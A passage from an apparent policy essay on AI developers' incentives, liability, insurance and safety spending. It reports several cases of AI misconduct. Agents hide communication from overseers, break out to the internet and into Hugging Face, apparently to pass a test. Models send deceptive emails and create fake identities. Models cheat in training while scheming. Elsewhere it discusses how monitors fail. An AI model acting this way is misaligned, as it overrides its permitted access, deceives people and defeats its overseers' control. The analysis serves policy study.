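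Leaders in AI may also not fully believe their own estimates of the risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, puts more weight on psychology than on incentives. It suggests that people in the field have grown used to extreme risks, become attached to hopeful plans, and never fully imagined the disasters they discuss. By comparison, bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years.

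The death of Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, offers some support for this explanation. He was killed in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Like Marshal Nedelin beside his leaking missile, he was fully exposed to the danger. The same weakness may be worse in AI, because people who judged the danger unacceptable were less likely to found AI companies.

### The belief that someone else will build it

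Developers have another reason to continue if they expect rivals to build the same system. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calls this the standard answer to why nobody stops. Elon Musk gave a version of it in June 2025 when explaining why he had overcome his reluctance to develop AI: "So you can either be a spectator or a participant."

The $1 trillion developer discussed earlier might believe there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. If withdrawing would remove that danger, it should withdraw rather than continue for the sake of $50 billion. But if rivals would carry on and its withdrawal would lower the chance only to 19%, it would save an expected $10 billion and give up an expected $40 billion, so it would continue despite believing the danger was very high. In Tan's model, withdrawing would not reduce the developer's expected loss from catastrophe.

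This argument excuses some people more than others. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, points out that a researcher who quits affects the outcome only to the extent that he or she is better than the replacement. A reader replied that the head of an AI company controls far more resources, and so would have less reason to keep building if he or she valued survival and thought the danger was near. The excuse is weakest for a company with a long lead, whose rivals may be following its published work.

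The same essay considers letting AI companies collude to slow down, which competition law normally discourages. Collusion would help with a danger they all share, but each company would be tempted to cheat, and together they might become too powerful. Bargaining with the public would be even harder. Another reader noted that Coase's solution needs secure property rights, which an AI takeover could destroy along with the governments that enforce them.

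Nearly all the harm from a global catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it, even if its owners and staff lost everything. The danger to themselves could still deter the owners and staff if they believed it was high and thought they could reduce it by holding back. Calculating their share of the harm therefore resolves only part of the dispute, because it doesn't establish how high the danger is or whether rivals would also hold back.

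### When training hides the fault

Developers may protect outsiders without trying to if the same faults also affect customers. One could compare AI misalignment to employee dishonesty or false accounting, both of which companies spend money to prevent. If every dangerous tendency first appeared as repeated, annoying failures, developers would have to fix it to keep their customers.

That reasoning fails if a developer can remove the symptoms of misalignment without removing the cause. Suppose a developer finds its AI system committing accounting fraud and trains it by penalizing every fraud that reviewers detect. The training might make the system honest, or only teach it to avoid the kinds of fraud that reviewers catch. The system's record would improve either way, and the developer would have little commercial reason to find out which had happened.

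In an example with invented numbers, a fault would do $100 million of harm to customers and, later, another $100 million to outsiders. The developer bears 80% of the harm to customers and 1% of the harm to outsiders. It can spend $10 million to train away everything customers notice, which leaves the danger to outsiders unchanged, or $40 million to remove the cause of both harms.

| What the developer does | Cost to the developer | Total cost to everyone |
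|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $81 million | $200 million |
| Removes the visible symptoms | $11 million | $110 million |
| Removes the cause | $40 million | $40 million |

Without the cheap method, the developer would choose the cure and outsiders would be safe. When the cheap method is available, the developer uses it to remove the symptoms. The developer then has only $1 million left to lose, so the cure will never pay for itself. The cheap method makes the developer better off but more than doubles the total cost.

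Nobody knows how often hiding a fault will be cheaper than fixing it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* distinguishes models that behave well where people can check them from models that behave well for the right reasons, which are more likely to behave well elsewhere too. In the essay's view, people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing their work directly. But Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes it easier for a dangerous capability to go unnoticed before release.

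The way companies choose models could also favor hidden faults. According to Redwood Research, training often mistakenly rewards cheating, while companies look for models that behave well in use. A model that cheats during training but behaves well afterward does well by both standards. Such a model might be harmless, or it might be a schemer, which behaves well as a strategy for gaining power later.

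In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) made the related argument that solving some safety problems can do harm. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow deployment while a problem they understand appears unsolved, but they may allow it despite problems that are obscure to them. Solving the problems they understand can therefore bring deployment forward, which leaves less time to solve the obscure ones.

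Wei Dai's argument depends on leaders delaying deployment until the problems they understand are solved. One reader doubted that they would, because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If obvious problems don't delay deployment, solving them does not bring deployment forward and may do some good. Some obvious problems may also have to be solved first, because the methods that fix them are the starting point for fixing the obscure ones.

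### Which alignment research pays for itself?

If the claim about shares is right, we would expect competing developers to spend more per unit of preventable harm on alignment research that protects their customers and their own work than on other alignment research. The table lists the claim's predictions for when no law or public pressure intervenes.

| Alignment research | Who benefits first | Predicted spending relative to the harm |
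|---|---|---|
| Making models complete tasks reliably | Customers | High |
| Catching models that cheat on tasks | Customers and the developer | High where cheating is easy to detect |
| Overseeing in-house AI agents | The developer | High for frequent or expensive faults |
| Stopping agents from harming other companies | Outsiders | Low, except where the victims can trace the harm |
| Checking whether good behavior hides bad aims | Mostly outsiders | Low |
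| Preventing rare or catastrophic failures | Everyone | Very low |

A developer's oversight of its in-house AI agents is outsiders' best hope for protection they don't have to pay for. A developer will probably run its most capable systems internally before selling them, so an AI that would escape human control might start by misusing the developer's own computers. Monitoring that the developer installed to protect its research could then protect outsiders too.

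A monitor that catches common faults may miss rare ones. Suppose a company reviews records of 10,000 tasks done by its AI agents. It should find about 200 examples of a fault that occurs once in every 50 tasks. If a fault occurs once in 100 million tasks, the company has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an example. Yet if its agents carry out a billion tasks a day, the rare fault will occur about ten times a day. Researchers would have to search for it deliberately, and finding it would be unlikely to save the company money unless the fault was about to cause a disaster.

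In Pinter's model, each company also spends only as much on verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder, as its own losses justify. Society would therefore gain if companies moved a little money from computing capacity to verification, because useful output would stay about the same and the risk to everyone would fall. Adding verification without cutting capacity is less clearly beneficial in the model, because it makes AI more productive, which raises wages and makes useful work less profitable for each company.

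These incentives could become more important as AI systems do more of the research. Redwood Research expects that once AI systems are capable enough, developers will quickly have to hand over nearly all safety work to them. Much of that work is conceptual and hard to check, and the models Redwood tested often seemed to put little effort into such tasks. Redwood thought commercial pressure would lead developers to fix faults that are easy to notice and measure, but doubted that pressure alone would get the rest fixed.

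AI systems may become excellent at capabilities research while their safety research remains unreliable. A faster program or a higher test score gives a developer a clear signal to train on. An argument that a future system will be safe gives a much weaker signal, so the developer may reward an AI system for an argument that only sounds convincing. The developer could then devote half of its AI systems' research time to alignment, and alignment would get much less than half of the useful results. It could correct this by paying human experts to check the work, but their time is expensive and the delay would set it back in the race.

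As with NASA and Hanford, the best test is how one developer divides its effort. It would count against the claim if a developer assigned many of its best researchers, human and AI, to hidden and catastrophic failures without pressure from customers, regulators or a scandal. Total alignment spending is not enough to test the claim, because a company could report a very large alignment budget and spend nearly all of it on making its products more reliable.

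## How much outside harm can law and insurance return to AI developers?

Those predictions leave out the law. A court can order a developer to pay for harm to people who never dealt with it, which turns some external harm into internal harm. The amount depends on the victims' chance of winning and on how much the developer can afford to pay. If victims have a 30% chance of winning full damages for an accident that causes $10 million in harm, the developer expects to pay $3 million, or 30% of the harm.

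### Three rules for an injured stranger

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the controls of a chemical plant and causes a leak that does $10 million of harm to people living nearby. Whether the agent's developer has to pay them depends on which rule the court applies.

Negligence is the usual rule in American law. The neighbors would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the leak. If the developer had used the normal safeguards, it would probably owe nothing. In a post for LawAI, a research institute, the law professor Gabriel Weil predicted that courts would ask only whether a company had used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices, not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knew about aligning it. Similarly, after a car crash, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether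 the benefits of driving a heavy vehicle justified the extra danger to others. Negligence law therefore gives a developer a reason to use known safeguards but much less reason to discover better ones.

Under product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, including injuries to bystanders, even if the maker was careful. Lawfare, a legal publication, traces the rule to the rise of mass production, when factories' methods became too secret or complicated for the public to judge. The neighbors would have to show that the AI model was a product and that it was defective. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) notes that courts are unsure whether AI models count as products. To decide whether a design is defective, American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, so the neighbors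 would face much of the difficulty of proving negligence.

Strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, is the toughest rule. The developer would owe the full $10 million, no matter how careful it had been, if the neighbors could show that its system caused the leak.

### Is advanced AI like dynamite?

The case for strict liability, the toughest rule, is that some danger remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that this is true of advanced models because their guardrails are bound to be imperfect and their hacking skills are improving quickly. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. Porcaro suggests that victims might recover their full loss from either the company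 hosting a model or the person using it.

He concedes that courts have traditionally applied the rule to activities that threaten injury and property damage. It may not cover stolen data and financial losses, the most likely results of a break-in. State legislatures could settle the question. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill they could adopt, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says that victims can't prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies, which have little ability to test or fix the model. Those companies may also be too poor to pay.

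In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, an October *Fortune* newsletter, Kahn (2026) lists three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The second objection is plausible because a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't withdraw the model, monitor its users or charge them for the risk. Losing some open models might be good if they would have done more harm than good, just as Texas gained when its bonding rule drove out the worst oil producers. But much of the benefit of open models goes to people who pay the developer nothing, so strict liability could also stop releases that are worthwhile overall.

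The third objection is that liability could push developers to take control of how their systems are used. A developer that must pay for any harm a law firm's AI agent causes might prefer to sell legal services itself and supervise the agent directly. That could make AI safer but leave customers with fewer companies to choose from.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, thinks existing product liability is enough. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global slowdown in AI development, and Sacks replied, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes the reply and agrees that liability is a central issue. Sacks's position has some appeal because liability lets each company find its cheapest precautions and doesn't require officials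 to predict which model will be dangerous.

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, also wants AI companies to pay for the damage they do, but doesn't think this is an argument against regulation. For an accident like the chemical leak, Sacks could be right if courts decide that models are products. His argument is much weaker when victims can't identify the developer or the harm exceeds the developer's assets.

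### Where lawsuits stop working

Even fairly sophisticated victims have difficulty identifying who harmed them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't realize for nearly a week that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Reuters reporting that Porcaro cites. People with fewer resources may never find out who was responsible. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. His AI agent allegedly got him one by breaking into the booking software and removing another customer. Even when the cause is known, the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customized the agent and its user may blame one another.

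Many cases also end before a court rules on liability. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google, arguing that they were strictly liable for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been using a Character.AI chatbot. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit after the parties agreed to settle, so the case never established whether the companies were liable. By mid-October 2026 Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy, according to Kahn. People with claims against a bankrupt company generally have to share what is left with its other creditors.

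Much larger harms can leave even the richest developers unable to pay for the damage they cause. If courts valued each life at $10 million, a developer worth $1 trillion would run out of money at 100,000 deaths. A precaution that limited an accident to 100,000 deaths instead of a million wouldn't reduce what the developer paid. Weil concluded in Noema that direct liability can't regulate risks too large to insure, because a company has no financial reason to care about further harm once it would already be bankrupt. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts or killed everyone.

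Liability also does not remove the contest effect. In another post for LawAI, Weil explained that one laboratory's advance could lead its rivals to move faster and take less care. He thought making the first laboratory pay for the resulting harm would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting damages for the worst catastrophes in advance, because nobody could collect them afterward. When a misaligned system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe that didn't happen.

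Weil gives an example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. An AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some become ill. This failure shows that the system is misaligned, but people can survive it. Suppose that deploying the system also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, extinction would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so the developer would owe one-millionth of that, $80 billion, in punitive damages.

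Each injured patient would receive

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, here $80 billion. CP is the patient's compensation, and CT is the expected total for everyone whose injuries can be compensated. EP measures how closely the patient's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve such injuries also halve the risk, EP is 1, and if they reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this figure across all the injuries.

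For example, the system might do $50 million of harm by coercing patients and another $50 million by miscalculating doses. Suppose EP is 0.9 for coercion, which reflects a dangerous disposition, and 0.1 for the miscalculations. The coerced patients would then share $72 billion of the punitive damages, and the patients given wrong doses would share $8 billion. If the developer had fixed only the dose calculations before the trial, it would have saved $50 million in compensation but still owed the full $80 billion in punitive damages, which it could reduce only by making a catastrophe less likely.

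N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators could list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to try. Juries would choose a figure from the range that experts consider reasonable. But experts' estimates of AI risk can differ a thousandfold, and the damages would differ by the same factor.

American law would also have to change to allow the punitive award in this example, which is 800 times the compensation. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional.

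Even then, a $1 trillion developer could pay for at most a one-in-80,000 chance of extinction. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe is thousands of times higher, although he was not describing a single release. The proposal also depends on near misses. If only one dangerous system in ten produced a near miss before a catastrophe, the award would have to be ten times larger, or $800 billion, for developers to pay the right amount on average. A developer whose system produced no near miss would pay nothing. Weil acknowledges this limit in his second LawAI post. The limit would matter most for a developer that had trained its system to avoid every visible failure without removing the cause.

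### What nuclear insurance covers

A law requiring insurance could make a developer pay before anything goes wrong. Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. By itself, insurance lowers the share of harm a company bears, because the insurer pays the claim. It encourages care only if safer companies pay lower premiums or the insurer refuses to cover reckless ones.

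Insurers have been pulling back from covering AI. In April 2026, state insurance commissioners were reported to have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that ordinary insurance can't handle extreme AI risks and recommends catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

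The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the worst reactor accidents, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from lawsuits. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 in response. Since 2024 the operator of a large reactor has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, whoever was at fault. With about 95 reactors and a surcharge for legal costs, about $16 billion is available in total.

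The Act caps the industry's liability at that total. Congress has promised only to consider what further action is needed if damages exceed it. In 2016, Japan's government estimated that compensation and cleanup outside the plant after the Fukushima accident would cost about 13.5 trillion yen, then roughly $120 billion. The American fund would cover less than a seventh of that.

The Price-Anderson Act also does little to make the responsible operator pay. If a company's only reactor caused $16 billion of harm, the company would contribute about $158 million, or 1%, the same as a company whose only reactor had no accident. The operator's main loss would be the reactor itself. Because the Act makes the industry as a whole pay for much of the harm, operators have one more reason to inspect one another through INPO.

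*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a three-part scheme based partly on Price-Anderson. Frontier developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would back the insurance for the most extreme events. Federal backing would compensate victims at taxpayers' expense, so developers would not bear the cost of the largest harms unless the government charged them according to their risk.

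A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would instead make other AI companies pay what the responsible one could not. If six developers worth $1 trillion each shared the cost of a $120 trillion catastrophe, together they could cover 5% of it, compared with 0.8% for one alone. The proposal's main benefit might be to give each company a financial reason to monitor the others.

### An insurer owned by the racers

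In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose that frontier developers set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They consider the courts too slow and poorly equipped for the task, and note that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers rather than in expert investigations. Trout works for a company that insures AI, according to a note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

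Their model is the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* explains that homeowners there didn't bear the full cost of their carelessness when fires spread. Besides paying claims, the insurer encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment.

Suppose five developers formed a mutual insurer that shared claims equally up to $50 billion. If one of them caused a $50 billion accident, it would pay $10 billion and its four rivals would pay $40 billion. Joining the mutual would cut a company's share of the harm to a fifth if it could have afforded the whole bill. To offset this, the mutual would have to charge riskier members more or refuse to cover them. Its members would be unusually good inspectors, because they build similar systems and would have $40 billion at stake.

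The members of an AI mutual would also be competitors, with secrets to protect and a reason to exaggerate one another's faults. The mutual would have no evidence about a loss of control, whereas an insurer in Philadelphia could learn from many fires how much brick reduced the risk. It would have plenty of evidence about break-ins and deleted files, so its premiums would probably encourage developers to prevent common accidents first.

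### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Anthropic's Amodei. Their companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

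1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone involved and oversee the repairs.

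The accord contains no penalties or new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The outside auditors could find problems that a company's own staff missed. But under the accord, each company will "partner with" its auditor (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). This presumably means that the company chooses and pays the auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes such arrangements because the auditor loses nothing if it is wrong. Car insurers, by contrast, pay when their customers injure other people,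 so they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

The accord might still influence lawsuits, because victims could argue that a company that ignored controls it had publicly promised did not take reasonable care. However, the accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan doubted that it would slow the race.

### Binding law in America and Europe

American federal policy on frontier AI is still mostly voluntary. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models with the government (CGTN, 2026). The final order gave the government 30 days to review models, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. The White House then ordered frontier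 developers to disclose such incidents immediately and help affected organizations repair the damage. Kahn called this the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of the developers.

Most of the binding American rules come from the states. According to Humanoid Liability, a legal information site, companies in California can't escape liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but the law doesn't make them strictly liable. Another California law requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The White House has proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

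Illinois bill SB 3444 would reduce developers' liability. It defines a critical harm as, among other things, the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect a developer from liability for such harm if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A merely negligent developer could therefore owe $900 million for a $900 million accident but nothing for a $2 billion one. Munis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic backed an opposing one.

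The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed regulators to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, which would be up to $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

Europe has moved less consistently on compensation. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have helped victims get evidence from AI companies and prove what caused their injuries, according to AI Standard of Care. But Inhumain (2026) explains that a revised product liability directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and covers bystanders as well as customers. Courts can presume a defect when a product is too complex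 for the victim to prove one. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

### Paying for harm or only revealing it

The table separates the arrangements that make the responsible developer pay from those that mainly tell other people about the danger.

| Arrangement | Does the responsible developer bear more of the harm? | Who learns about the danger? |
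|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Only for careless failures that victims can prove | The court, unless the case settles |
| Strict liability | Yes, up to its assets, if victims can trace the harm | The court, unless the case settles |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Yes, if a near miss comes first | Juries and expert witnesses |
| A fund like Price-Anderson's | Slightly, since its rivals pay most of the cost | Rivals, if they inspect one another |
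| A mutual insurer | Only if riskier members pay more | Rivals |
| White House accord | No | Outside auditors and the company's board |
| EU AI Act | No, but it can be fined for breaking the rules | Regulators |

Better information can increase payments when it reaches people who can use it. If incident reports raised the victims' chance of winning from 10% to 50%, a solvent developer would bear five times as much of the harm from a break-in. A report that goes only to the company's board doesn't have this effect, although it may persuade the directors to act.

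For a $120 trillion catastrophe, the same improvement would raise a $1 trillion developer's share only from about 0.08% to 0.4%. No rule about who pays afterward can raise it much further. A regulator that could block a release, or an insurer whose approval the law required, could still prevent the harm, but either would have to recognize the danger in advance.

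## What has moved AI developers to spend on safety?

Frontier developers publish very little about what they spend on safety, and each decides for itself what to count. The most useful recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Research driven by AI systems took about 12%, which may include some of the safety work.

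Those percentages leave out the chips that serve customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research, which is only a guess, 6% of the research spending would be about $300 million for the quarter. It is hard to tell what the money bought, because safety work could include both a test that stops a coding model from faking its results and a search for hidden aims. The week ended one day before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the estimate can't show how that news affected spending.

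Estimates of staff numbers are even rougher. Olson (2026) guessed in March, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

OpenAI once promised far more than 6%. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new "Superalignment" team that would work out how to control AI much more capable than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never kept the pledge. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to reports that Quartz summarized. The company disbanded the team in May 2024 after its two heads resigned. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's actual share at 1 to 2%, according to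 the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount would soon have been a small share of its spending on computing. By You's count, that spending roughly triples every year, so a fifth of the 2023 bill would be less than 1% of the bill three years later. Chips were scarce across the industry, so refused requests alone don't prove that OpenAI was indifferent. But the team that lost the competition for chips was working on the danger for which a developer bears the smallest share of the harm.

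### What the companies' papers were about

Published research provides more detail than budgets do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts the papers by subject and examines how each kind of work could help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators or the usefulness of its products.

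| Subject | Papers | What a company could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful products and fewer offensive replies |
| Interpreting what happens inside models | 19 | Easier hiring, and perhaps better models later |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Products fit for high-stakes work |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Evidence to show regulators and the public |
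| Power-seeking | 3 | Little, and agents may become less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products |
| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Little in the near term |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Fewer embarrassing leaks and easier compliance |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Little, with some legal and publicity risk |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Agents that cooperate better, but blame for failures is unclear |
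| Controlling AI that may be misaligned | 0 | Little, except wider use of risky models |

The subject with the most papers, training on human feedback, was also the most profitable. It began as a safety technique but also made chatbots much more pleasant to use. The subjects with few or no papers mostly concern dangers that customers can't see or that nobody can trace to one company.

Liability may even discourage some of this work. A company that builds a deceptive model to study deception creates evidence that it knew about the danger. Delaney and colleagues point out that a court might then be more likely to find the company negligent if one of its products deceived somebody. A rule meant to make developers bear more of the harm could therefore make them less willing to look for hidden faults.

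Two subjects don't fit the pattern well. Honest models would be very valuable to customers, yet the companies published only three papers on them. Interpretability had the second-most papers, even though few customers notice it and its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than its incentives.

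The counts are also a poor measure of effort, since one paper may take two people a month and another a large team a year. Companies have good reasons to keep some work secret, such as defenses that attackers could study. The search missed some of DeepMind's work on interacting agents, and a commenter on Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, checked the field he knew and assumed that all the data were fairly noisy. The same researchers counted the papers and judged the incentives, which makes it easier to find a match between the counts and the incentives.

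*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly concluded from a later count that business incentives increasingly shape the companies' research priorities. It also found that safety and reliability papers from each of the three companies had far more citations than those from any leading American university it tracked. Much of what outsiders know about AI safety therefore comes from work that these companies chose to do and publish.

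### Flattery and the promise to pause

When customers can see a fault, a developer may correct it within days. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Throughout the weekend, users posted examples of it flattering them and praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and then published two explanations of what had gone wrong.

Customers had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers had felt something was off before the launch, but that users in a trial seemed to like the new version. It had no specific test for flattery, so it trusted the users. It had also begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have rewarded the model for pleasing them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many people objected that it brought the model back for paying customers. Commercial pressure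 removed the most ridiculous flattery, but it did not consistently favor a truthful model.

Commitments about catastrophic risk have no such audience. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

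The belief that someone else will build the technology anyway may be partly right. But in Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still achieves about a quarter of what three labs could achieve by slowing down together, though it bears the full burden of doing so.

The flattery case and the broken promise are also hard to compare because the companies stood to lose such different amounts. OpenAI could return to the previous version of GPT-4o almost immediately and lose very little, while a developer that paused training might lose its position in the race. Anthropic's decision is what the claim about shares predicts, but a company that bore all the harm might also have hesitated to promise such a sacrifice if it thought the pause would achieve little.

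### The Hugging Face break-in

The best test so far began inside OpenAI in the spring of 2026. According to the company's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that AI agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. The managers who dealt with the consequences six weeks later did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

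On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out a shared service that OpenAI's researchers used. The security team opened an investigation the next day and rebuilt the service by July 8. OpenAI then resumed testing how well its models could hack. The agents got back onto the internet the same day, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for ways to pass their test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it.

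On July 20, after an alert about suspicious activity on its internal systems, OpenAI discovered its part in the attack. The agents had by then gained control of one of its research clusters. The company announced its involvement on July 21 and later found that the agents had breached four other services, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI already had software that could have alerted it to the problem earlier. The software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI used it on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The tested models also lacked some protections that customers' models had. OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, and found that attacks on computer infrastructure could become more than 100 times less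 likely.

So OpenAI had put its best safeguards where failures would hurt its customers or its own research, and left them off a test that could hurt strangers. This closely fits the predictions about misalignment. But OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards to find out how dangerous its models were, which is safety work. It had also considered large training runs riskier than tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body with no product to sell, made much the same mistake. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with internet access and some safety filters turned off. In July, the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities. The institute said a few connected behaviors accounted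 for all 19 actions. Its experience suggests that testers underestimated what their models would do, whether or not they were under commercial pressure.

Other companies found similar incidents once they looked. After the news about OpenAI, Anthropic checked its records and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access after testers accidentally connected them to the internet. Meta then disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems and changed them during a test that Irregular, an outside testing firm, had set up incorrectly. Irregular said the model had not escaped from a closed environment, which made the case more like Anthropic's than OpenAI's.

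### What OpenAI gave up

By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of computing on specialized chips (GPUs) to investigate the break-in. Experts told Forlini this was worth $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chip. At Anthropic's rate of spending on computing, $15 million would last less than four hours. OpenAI may also have taken the chips from research it had already paid for.

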